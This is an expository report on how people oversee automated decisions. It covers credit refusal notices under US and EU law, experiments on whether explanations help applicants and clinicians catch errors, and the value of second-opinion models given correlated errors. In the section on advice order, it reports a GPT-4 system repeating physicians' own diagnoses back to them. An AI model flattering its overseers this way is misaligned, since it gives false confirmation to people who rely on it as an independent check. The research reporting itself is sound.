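The bail trials provide little evidence about such challenges. Dane County gave defence lawyers the score only in hearings where the commissioner also had it, so the results cannot separate the effect of the lawyers' use of it from that of the commissioner's. Utah's judges decided without any lawyers present. Agreement with the PSA rose by about the same amount in both places, but they differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what effect the lawyers had. A better test would give the score to the judge in every case and randomly vary whether the defence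 gets it in advance, with time to check it.

A lawyer can check the inputs without knowing statistics. The PSA's printout lists the events behind each input, so she can ask her client whether the missed court date in his record was really his. Automated records do have gaps. Utah's software could not read some records from other states, and the trial had to leave out the people with those records. Correcting a wrong entry can change the score in minutes, but correct entries would not have made the PSA's forecasts much more accurate in Dane County. To challenge the forecast itself, the lawyer would need local figures on how often people with her client's score return to court.

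## Standard-form explanations in credit and medicine

A refused loan applicant, unlike a defendant contesting a risk score, usually has no lawyer and gets only a letter, so what he can check depends on its contents. Lawmakers have therefore required structured disclosure, meaning information in a standard form.

### What an American lender must disclose

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons in what is called an adverse action notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, in which lawmakers argued that people would benefit from learning, for instance, that their "short residence in the area" had counted against them. Congress also wanted applicants to be able to correct any wrong information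 the lender had used.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives lenders 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of his car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses him, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

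A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

When a lender has used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to give the applicant his credit score, the range of possible scores, up to four key factors that lowered the score (or five in some cases), and notice of his rights to a free report and to dispute errors in it (Federal Register, 2011). These factors explain the score, which may not be why the lender refused him, so they do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires. The extra rights also depend on how the lender obtained a record, such as a rental history (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

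None of these rules exempts a lender whose model is too complex to explain. The CFPB said so explicitly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), and added that lenders who use software to approximate a model's reasons must be able to verify the approximation. A second CFPB circular (2023) addressed lenders who tick a reason on a sample form even though it doesn't match the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

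As the consumer organisation NCLC (2025) pointed out, the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation, so a lender that uses AI must still give accurate reasons. But applicants can no longer cite a current CFPB document that rules out complexity as an excuse.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the provisions on disparate impact, which covered lending policies that harm a protected group without a legitimate business reason. An applicant will therefore still learn from the notice that length of residence counted against her, but Regulation B no longer helps her argue that this factor unfairly excludes people of her race. Two organisations challenged the changes in a federal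 court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations must describe an automated system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person can then request the personal data the system used, correct factual errors and ask for human review. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) says that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that state rules extend the law to those two activities. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal duties. Lathrop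 GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and consider the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the system.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors and approves anyone who reaches 200. An applicant paid off a debt last year, but the lender's data still show it as unpaid, so he gets only 140 points.

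| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 38 | 40 |
| Share of card limit in use | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 44 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 40 | 46 |
| Total | 140 | 205 | 240 |

The CFPB's interpretation accepts two methods for choosing the reasons, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can choose the factors where the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed. Here the largest gaps are unpaid debts (35 points), time at address (18), card use (12) and income (5). Or it can compare him with all applicants, which makes the gap for card use (30 points) larger than the gap for time at address (20). A lender that gave only two reasons could lawfully list unpaid debts and time at address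 under the first method, or unpaid debts and card use under the second.

This subtraction works because each factor contributes its own points. In a machine learning model, the effect of income may depend on the applicant's debts, so income has no single contribution of its own. Lenders can estimate a contribution with a method such as SHAP, which averages how much a factor changes the result when it is added to different sets of the other factors. These estimates are the approximations that the withdrawn circular told lenders to verify.

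### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this right to credit in two rulings. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have to tell them.

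The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

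American law requires companies to disclose the factors that counted in a decision. The Austrian ruling suggests that a company could explain what would have to change for the decision to be different, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

### One refusal letter in two forms

With reason codes, the applicant in the example would receive something like this:

> We have refused your application. The principal reasons are: unpaid debts; time at current address; share of card limit in use; income.

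A counterfactual letter might read:

> We have refused your application. We would have approved it if you had lived at your current address for eight years and used less than 10% of your card limit.

Suppose that eight years at an address earns 50 points and low card use earns 60. The applicant would then reach exactly 200, so the second letter is true, but it leaves out the lender's mistake. If the debt were correctly marked as paid, he would get 72 points for that factor instead of 10, reach 202, and deserve the loan today. Instead, he may spend years trying to qualify.

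A different counterfactual, "if you had no unpaid debts", would have alerted him immediately. Software that searches for a small change could pick either counterfactual, because it takes the data as correct. Reason codes are safer here because the lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason. Still, the first letter doesn't identify the debt, and the applicant may assume the debt is his car loan.

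### Do people plan better with reasons or instructions?

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, compared the two forms in three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses over three semesters, aiming to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent.

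Participants saw either reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order, or another kind of explanation. In some tasks, the timetable conflicted with the explanation, so following a counterfactual took three semesters when two would have been enough. The software that produced the explanation had no information about the timetable, just as a bank's software wouldn't have information about an applicant who can't work more shifts because of his children.

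| Alternative to reason codes | Accepted with alternative | Accepted with reason codes | Semesters with alternative, conflicting timetable | Semesters with reason codes, conflicting timetable | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 77.2% | 2.90 | 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's weight | 81.0% | 79.2% | 2.62 | 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 72.3% | 2.95 | 2.36 | 75% |

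One counterfactual did not significantly improve acceptance, and students lost almost half a semester when the timetable conflicted with it. Most participants simply followed it. With reason codes, they more often looked for a way around the timetable, such as taking courses in the second most important skill. The bar chart didn't help either, partly because some participants fixated on the longest bar.

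Two counterfactuals raised acceptance by 16 percentage points but again slowed students under a conflicting timetable. Upadhyay and colleagues give the delay more weight because real applicants nearly always have circumstances that aren't in an algorithm's data. But for a borrower, a second refusal could easily be worse than a few months' wait. A lender could reasonably give both the reasons for a refusal and two examples of changes that would have been enough for approval.

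The reason codes in these experiments were also more useful than American law requires. Participants knew that more stars always helped, while a borrower who reads "length of credit history" has to guess what would help. Because every refusal was correct, the experiments show how well people plan a new application but not whether they notice a wrong refusal.

### The FCA's test of whether people catch errors

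The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has tested how well people notice a lender's mistakes. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five loan decisions about invented applicants. Participants imagined being the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as true, and either accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each right answer.

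One acceptance and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- The algorithm relied only on past debt collection accounts, ignoring favourable facts such as an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. The first, a plain list, gave all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from, and the average for past applicants. The second gave only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third combined these details with the sources and averages, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly,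 followed by their opinions of the explanation.

| | Plain list of data | Factors and weights | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong data entry | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Over-weighted factor | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Ignored factor | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| All five decisions | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
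| Confident they could challenge errors | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62 | 74 | 75 | 78 |

Nearly everyone caught the wrong data entry, whichever explanation they saw. But compared with the plain list, the fullest explanation reduced detection of the over-weighted factor by 18 percentage points and of the ignored factor by 20, while confidence rose by 4. A lender that asked customers which letter they found sufficient would have chosen the one that least helped them detect these two errors.

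Belton and colleagues suggest that slightly more people may have spotted the wrong entry in the explanations with weights because these listed fewer items than the plain list. If so, the advantage could disappear for a model that uses more factors. They also hypothesize that information about the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether it followed its own rule, and to stop asking whether the rule makes sense. The decision rule provides the clearest evidence for this, because the last two explanations differed only in whether they included it. Adding it cut detection by 12 points for the over-weighted factor, 5 for the ignored factor and 2 for the wrong entry.

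The comparison with the plain list is harder to interpret because that list also included data the algorithm had ignored, and seeing a high income there may itself have prompted people to object. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation separately.

The two errors of logic are also less clear-cut than the false debt record. Belton and colleagues counted those refusals as wrong because their model predicted that the applicants would keep up with their payments. A real lender may choose to refuse anyone with a recent collection account, and an applicant who appealed on the grounds that the rule was foolish would probably lose. Participants who accepted the refusal after reading the rule may have been judging only whether the lender had applied its policy.

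Real applicants will probably catch a smaller share of wrong entries than the 92% caught in the experiment. Participants had the true profile in front of them, expected errors, and saw three wrong decisions out of five. They also saw the data the algorithm used, which a bare list of reason codes leaves out. A refused applicant has to remember what he owes and then make the effort to object.

Even if applicants did this well, many challenges would be mistaken. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants receive the plain list and 30 of the refusals result from a wrong entry. At the experiment's rates, about 28 of those 30 people would object, but so would about 58 of the 970 whom the lender had correctly refused. About two-thirds of the objections would therefore fail, which is tolerable if a reviewer can settle each one by looking at a receipt.

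### Explanations for clinicians

Doctors receive explanations before they decide and can compare them with the patient's findings, so they may be able to notice when an AI system is reasoning badly. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by giving 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with AI predictions. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

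Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly without AI. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the highlighted images and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not notice it. Sound predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without images and by 4.4 with them.

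Written reasoning may be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

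Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct, but their data only partly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis, so the reasoning did little to protect them from wrong advice. Radiologists who saw the five-item list did much worse, following its wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. A list may look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else.

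GPT-4's accuracy also varied by format. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on its list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences in a statistical model. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed the cases where AI support mattered most. The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven of the 20 cases per format, so they may not hold for other cases.

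A hospital choosing among these formats should prefer step-by-step reasoning to a list of five diagnoses, but should not count on it to catch the AI's mistakes. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues is another reason for caution, because physicians in it gave up correct answers after finding citations that seemed to support the AI. Spitzer and colleagues also note that a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

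### Model facts labels

Hospitals can also give clinicians a standard description of the model itself, which researchers call a model facts label, after the nutrition labels on food. It includes the model's purpose, the patients in its training data, its accuracy and when not to use it. A clinician who reads that a model does poorly in patients over 80 has a reason to distrust it that a highlighted X-ray would not give her. But she has to remember the warning when such a patient arrives, so the hospital would do better to display it in that patient's record.

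The US health department's office for health IT required much of this information in a 2024 rule known as HTI-1. From the start of 2025, makers of certified health record software had to provide 31 items about each predictive AI tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data and test results. In December 2025, the office proposed removing the requirement. Hospitals that want the information should therefore require it in their purchase contracts.

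### Drafting and testing a disclosure

A disclosure is most useful for helping applicants find false statements about themselves. They are less likely to notice that the lender gave one true fact too much weight or ignored another. They also cannot tell from their own letters whether the model treats one group worse than another or predicts badly overall, because those errors are visible only across many cases.

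For the applicant with the paid-off debt, a better letter would start with the record itself:

> Our records show one unpaid debt of $1,400, which a collection agency reported in March. This was the main reason for our refusal. If you have paid it, or it is not yours, you can send us proof using the enclosed form, and a member of staff will review the decision.

The letter should give the other principal reasons in the same way, with the recorded value, its source and the direction in which it counted. A second page can list all the data, including data the model didn't use. The FCA results are a good reason to leave out the decision rule unless the applicant asks for it. If the lender adds advice on reapplying, it should offer more than one route and keep the advice separate from the reasons, so nobody mistakes a suggestion for the cause of the refusal.

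The enclosed form matters because a clearer letter does little if people don't respond to it. If the share of errors noticed at the hypothetical lender rose from 60% to 92%, but still only one in five people who noticed an error contested it, the number remedied would rise from 1,620 to only 2,484 out of 30,000.

To test a letter, the lender could recruit volunteers, prepare mock refusals from each volunteer's real credit record, and alter one entry in some of them. This would be more realistic than using invented profiles, because the volunteers would have to rely on memory. As in other tests with seeded errors, most of the mock decisions should be correct. The lender should report results separately for each type of error, since an average can hide the harm done by a letter that helps with wrong entries but hurts with everything else.

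The lender would need roughly 390 people per version to detect an improvement from 50% to 60% in the share who catch an error, if each person judges one altered letter. It should also record how many complete the form. Asking people which version they like best takes little effort, but it would have favoured the less effective explanation in the FCA's experiment and, when timetables conflicted, in all three of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments.

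## Showing a second opinion beside the AI's advice

When a bank sends a refusal letter, it relies on the applicant to find any mistake after the decision has been made. The bank could look for mistakes earlier by having another person or model judge the same file separately, and showing the loan officer this second opinion beside the score. If the two advisers disagree about whether to lend, one of them is wrong, so the officer can tell that the file deserves her time without knowing how either adviser works.

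She learns less when the advisers agree, because they may both be right or may both have made the same mistake, and she cannot tell which from her screen. A second opinion is therefore useful only if the advisers tend to make mistakes on different files.

### How many errors disagreement exposes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. Call their error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then

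share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. In a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong must agree, so disagreement can't expose these errors. If both models have the same error rate e, the formula reduces to

share of the first model's errors exposed = (1 − e) × (1 − ρ)

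The table applies this to the hypothetical lender with 30,000 errors in 1,000,000 decisions, assuming the second model is also wrong 3% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Errors both models make | First model's errors exposed | Files on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 29,100 | 58,200 |
| 0.25 | 8,175 | 21,825 | 43,650 |
| 0.5 | 15,450 | 14,550 | 29,100 |
| 0.75 | 22,725 | 7,275 | 14,550 |

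In every row, the first model is wrong in half of the disputed files, compared with 3% of all files. An officer who decides the disputed files herself, and is right even slightly more than half the time, will correct more errors than she introduces. The method appeals mainly for this reason to lay overseers, who would do harm if they reviewed every file.

A less accurate second model can eliminate this advantage. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.77, the highest possible with these error rates. It then makes all 30,000 of the first model's errors and 20,000 more. The models disagree only on those 20,000 files, and the first model is right about all of them.

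Even very different models will share some errors. If both read a credit record that still lists a debt the applicant paid off last year, both will count that debt. To catch the mistake, the second adviser needs another source of information, such as a record from a different credit agency or a phone call to the applicant.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes one less useful as a check on another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even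 when different companies had built them. If that trend continues, better second advisers will make fewer errors but expose a smaller share of the first adviser's.

More recent models show the same problem. Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. If the lender's two models were like these, buying the second from another company would raise the share of errors exposed from about 46% to about 52%, which is worth having but still leaves nearly half the errors hidden.

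Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Chen also gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, so no vote among the models could have got those problems right. This was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though the figure is based on only 17 problems.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Kohli estimated how many independent votes such a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

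effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of human annotators were roughly twice as independent. The majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented, so disagreement did point to errors. But the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and an overseer who had to review two-thirds of the cases would not save much work.

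A majority vote can also hide the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If a designer shows only the winning answer, the overseer cannot see correct answers that lost the vote, although an overseer who saw them would still have to recognise which dissenting model to believe.

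Asking the same model several times does not replace a second adviser. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### A traffic light for trained physicians

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues found that trained physicians scored 14 points lower when some of the AI's advice was flawed. They tested a remedy the following year. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had training in using language models, and the trial's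 registration required at least ten hours of it.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. The percentage was the average confidence in the recommendation that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 reported when asked. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations, so only two of the three ratings came from other models.

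Physicians with the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. The cues improved on training alone, so a hospital that has already paid for training may still gain from adding a second opinion.

The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. How much each cue helped affects what a hospital needs to spend, because displaying an accuracy figure costs almost nothing, but a traffic light requires querying three models for every case. A trial that gave four groups of physicians one cue, the other, both or neither could separate the effects.

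The trial probably made the light look better than it would on a ward, partly because the researchers had planted the errors, so the raters were checking mistakes they had not made themselves. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and the other models would share many of them.

Second, half the recommendations were wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates how reliable an AI checker's warnings would be when errors are rare. For the best model tested, 63% of warnings would be correct if 5% of cases contained a fault, but only 25% if 1% did. By the same calculation, about 97% would be correct in a trial where half the cases were faulty. Physicians who rightly trust the warnings in such a trial might learn to ignore them at work, as they do with drug alerts.

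### Second opinions on every case or on request

Earlier experiments found much less benefit. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked crowd workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's opinion on every review. They followed the model less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

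Showing a second opinion would make a bank's decisions less accurate overall. When participants saw opinions from workers who usually agreed with the model, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. With effects of that size, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. At the hypothetical lender, where the model is wrong 3% of the time, officers would correct 3,600 more of its errors but wrongly reject about 59,000 more of its correct recommendations.

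In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, although the opinions were the same human ones as before. The label made no detectable difference, and accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request an opinion when they wanted one. Only about a third ever did. Overall, having the option still raised under-reliance. The results were more encouraging for the 31 people who requested at least one opinion from workers who usually agreed with the model. They followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar participants without the option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference could be chance.

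This is a small group, and people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on age or education doesn't account for. They were only slightly more likely to ask when the model was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%). An officer who trusts a wrong score has no reason to request a second opinion on it, so officers won't use a request button in many of the cases where automation bias causes harm.

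These experiments are not a good reason to give up on second opinions. The second advisers were poor. Lu and colleagues' agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed with the model most were right about 72% of the time, the middle group about 52%, and those who agreed least about 42%, which is worse than guessing. The participants were also in a hurry. In the first experiment, half of them finished within three minutes, too little time to read 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each. So the experiments show how mediocre advice affects people who are skimming, though some overworked loan officers may be in much the same position.

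The bank might do better to get a second opinion on every file but show it only when it differs from the first. The officer would not have to guess when to ask for one, and she would not get used to seeing a second opinion that nearly always matches. But people in the first experiment trusted the model less after any disagreement, whether or not the model was right. The second adviser therefore needs to be about as accurate as the first, and the bank should tell officers how often each side is right.

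### Double reading in breast screening

The strongest evidence for second opinions comes from breast screening. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and a consensus conference or an arbiter may then settle the case, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Most of these images show no cancer, so the second reading takes a lot of expert time.

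The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct that time better. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

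*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main results. The table combines them with figures on workload and cancers found from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
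| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | Baseline | 44% lower |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. They are a good test of the AI-supported method because finding more cancers at screening could just mean finding more harmless ones. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, and it did.

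The third and fourth rows matter most for the design of oversight. The catch rate rose without a rise in false alarms, so the radiologists were not simply suspecting cancer more readily. They must have had better information or used their attention better, without needing to understand how the AI calculated its scores.

Part of the reason may be that the AI and the radiologists miss partly different cancers. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, which by definition radiologists had not caught at screening. The AI and the radiologists still miss many of the same cancers, because lesions that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI.

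MASAI does not show whether the AI helped by sorting examinations, by assisting with detection or both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, cautions that the higher detection rate comes from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also points out that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Beginners might do worse, since wrong suggestions misled them most in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

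### Before or after the overseer's own judgment

Radiologists in MASAI could use the AI while reading mammograms. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and that this worked better than ordinary double reading. So screening can succeed whether or not radiologists see the AI's result while they read.

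*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing the AI's advice first with showing it after people had given their own answers. Seventy American physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. The AI alone scored almost 90%, so wrong advice was uncommon. This made the trial a weak test of the main danger in showing advice first, that the overseer adopts the AI's mistake.

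In the trial, the physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases it gave all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who sees her own diagnoses repeated will naturally take this as confirmation. Koyuturk and colleagues found the same sycophancy in their survival puzzles.

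An easy fix is for the software to send the model only the case, store its opinion, and reveal it after the overseer has recorded her own. Neither can then copy the other. But she has to judge every case from scratch, which is normal for a doctor but impossible for a lender with a million files. The lender could ask for an unaided judgment only on files where two models disagree.

### A person or another model

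People make more varied mistakes than language models do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found this for human annotators, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a larger gap in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study of 2,133 medical cases in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other models' errors.

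The reason to use a model for the second opinion is its lower cost. At 20 minutes a file, human second opinions on all of the lender's million files would take about 200 officers, while a model can produce them overnight. Participants in Lu's experiment reacted the same way to both labels, so the lender can choose by cost and by the errors each adviser makes, without worrying much about which one officers will find more persuasive.

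Brand is an unreliable guide to which model to buy for a second opinion. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on real hospital cases and found that their quality scores generally rose and fell together, with correlations of about 0.59. Claude 4.1 Opus was the least like the rest, and it differed even from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model of the same brand. An organisation therefore has to measure how much the models' performance overlaps on its own cases.

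Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for hospitals. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without help, the model diagnoses the same cases, and independent assessors sort the results into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. In their example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. They suggest rejecting a model if the actual rate of shared errors is more than, say, 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. In the example, it is 2.1 times that rate.

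That threshold looks too strict. The model in the example is right in 84% of the cases that clinicians get wrong, which would make it a very useful second opinion. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because the estimate is so imprecise. A hospital would do better to use the same four groups to calculate what share of its clinicians' errors the model exposes and how many false alarms it raises.

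### What happens when the advisers disagree

If the software shows the officer only two conflicting verdicts, she may side with whichever she already preferred, or lose faith in both. Lu and colleagues suggest giving people the reasons behind each opinion. Designers can go further and have two AI advocates argue opposite sides. But reasons can also mislead, as the citations did in the dermatology experiment.

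Escalation depends less on her reaction. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending a disputed case to an independent second clinician instead of deferring to either party. The lender's equivalent would be an officer who decides from the records before seeing either model's verdict. With an error correlation of 0.5, these officers would receive 29,100 files a year, enough work for about six people. If they decided 80% of the files correctly, they would correct 11,640 errors and replace 2,910 correct decisions with wrong ones.

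The designer also has to decide what the system does until someone resolves the dispute. If one mistake is much worse than the other, the system can take the safer course in the meantime. Sending a mammogram to the consensus conference when only the AI has flagged it is one example, because the conference takes a few minutes and a missed cancer may be fatal. A lender could hold back a refusal for a few days, provided it still meets its deadline for notifying the applicant.

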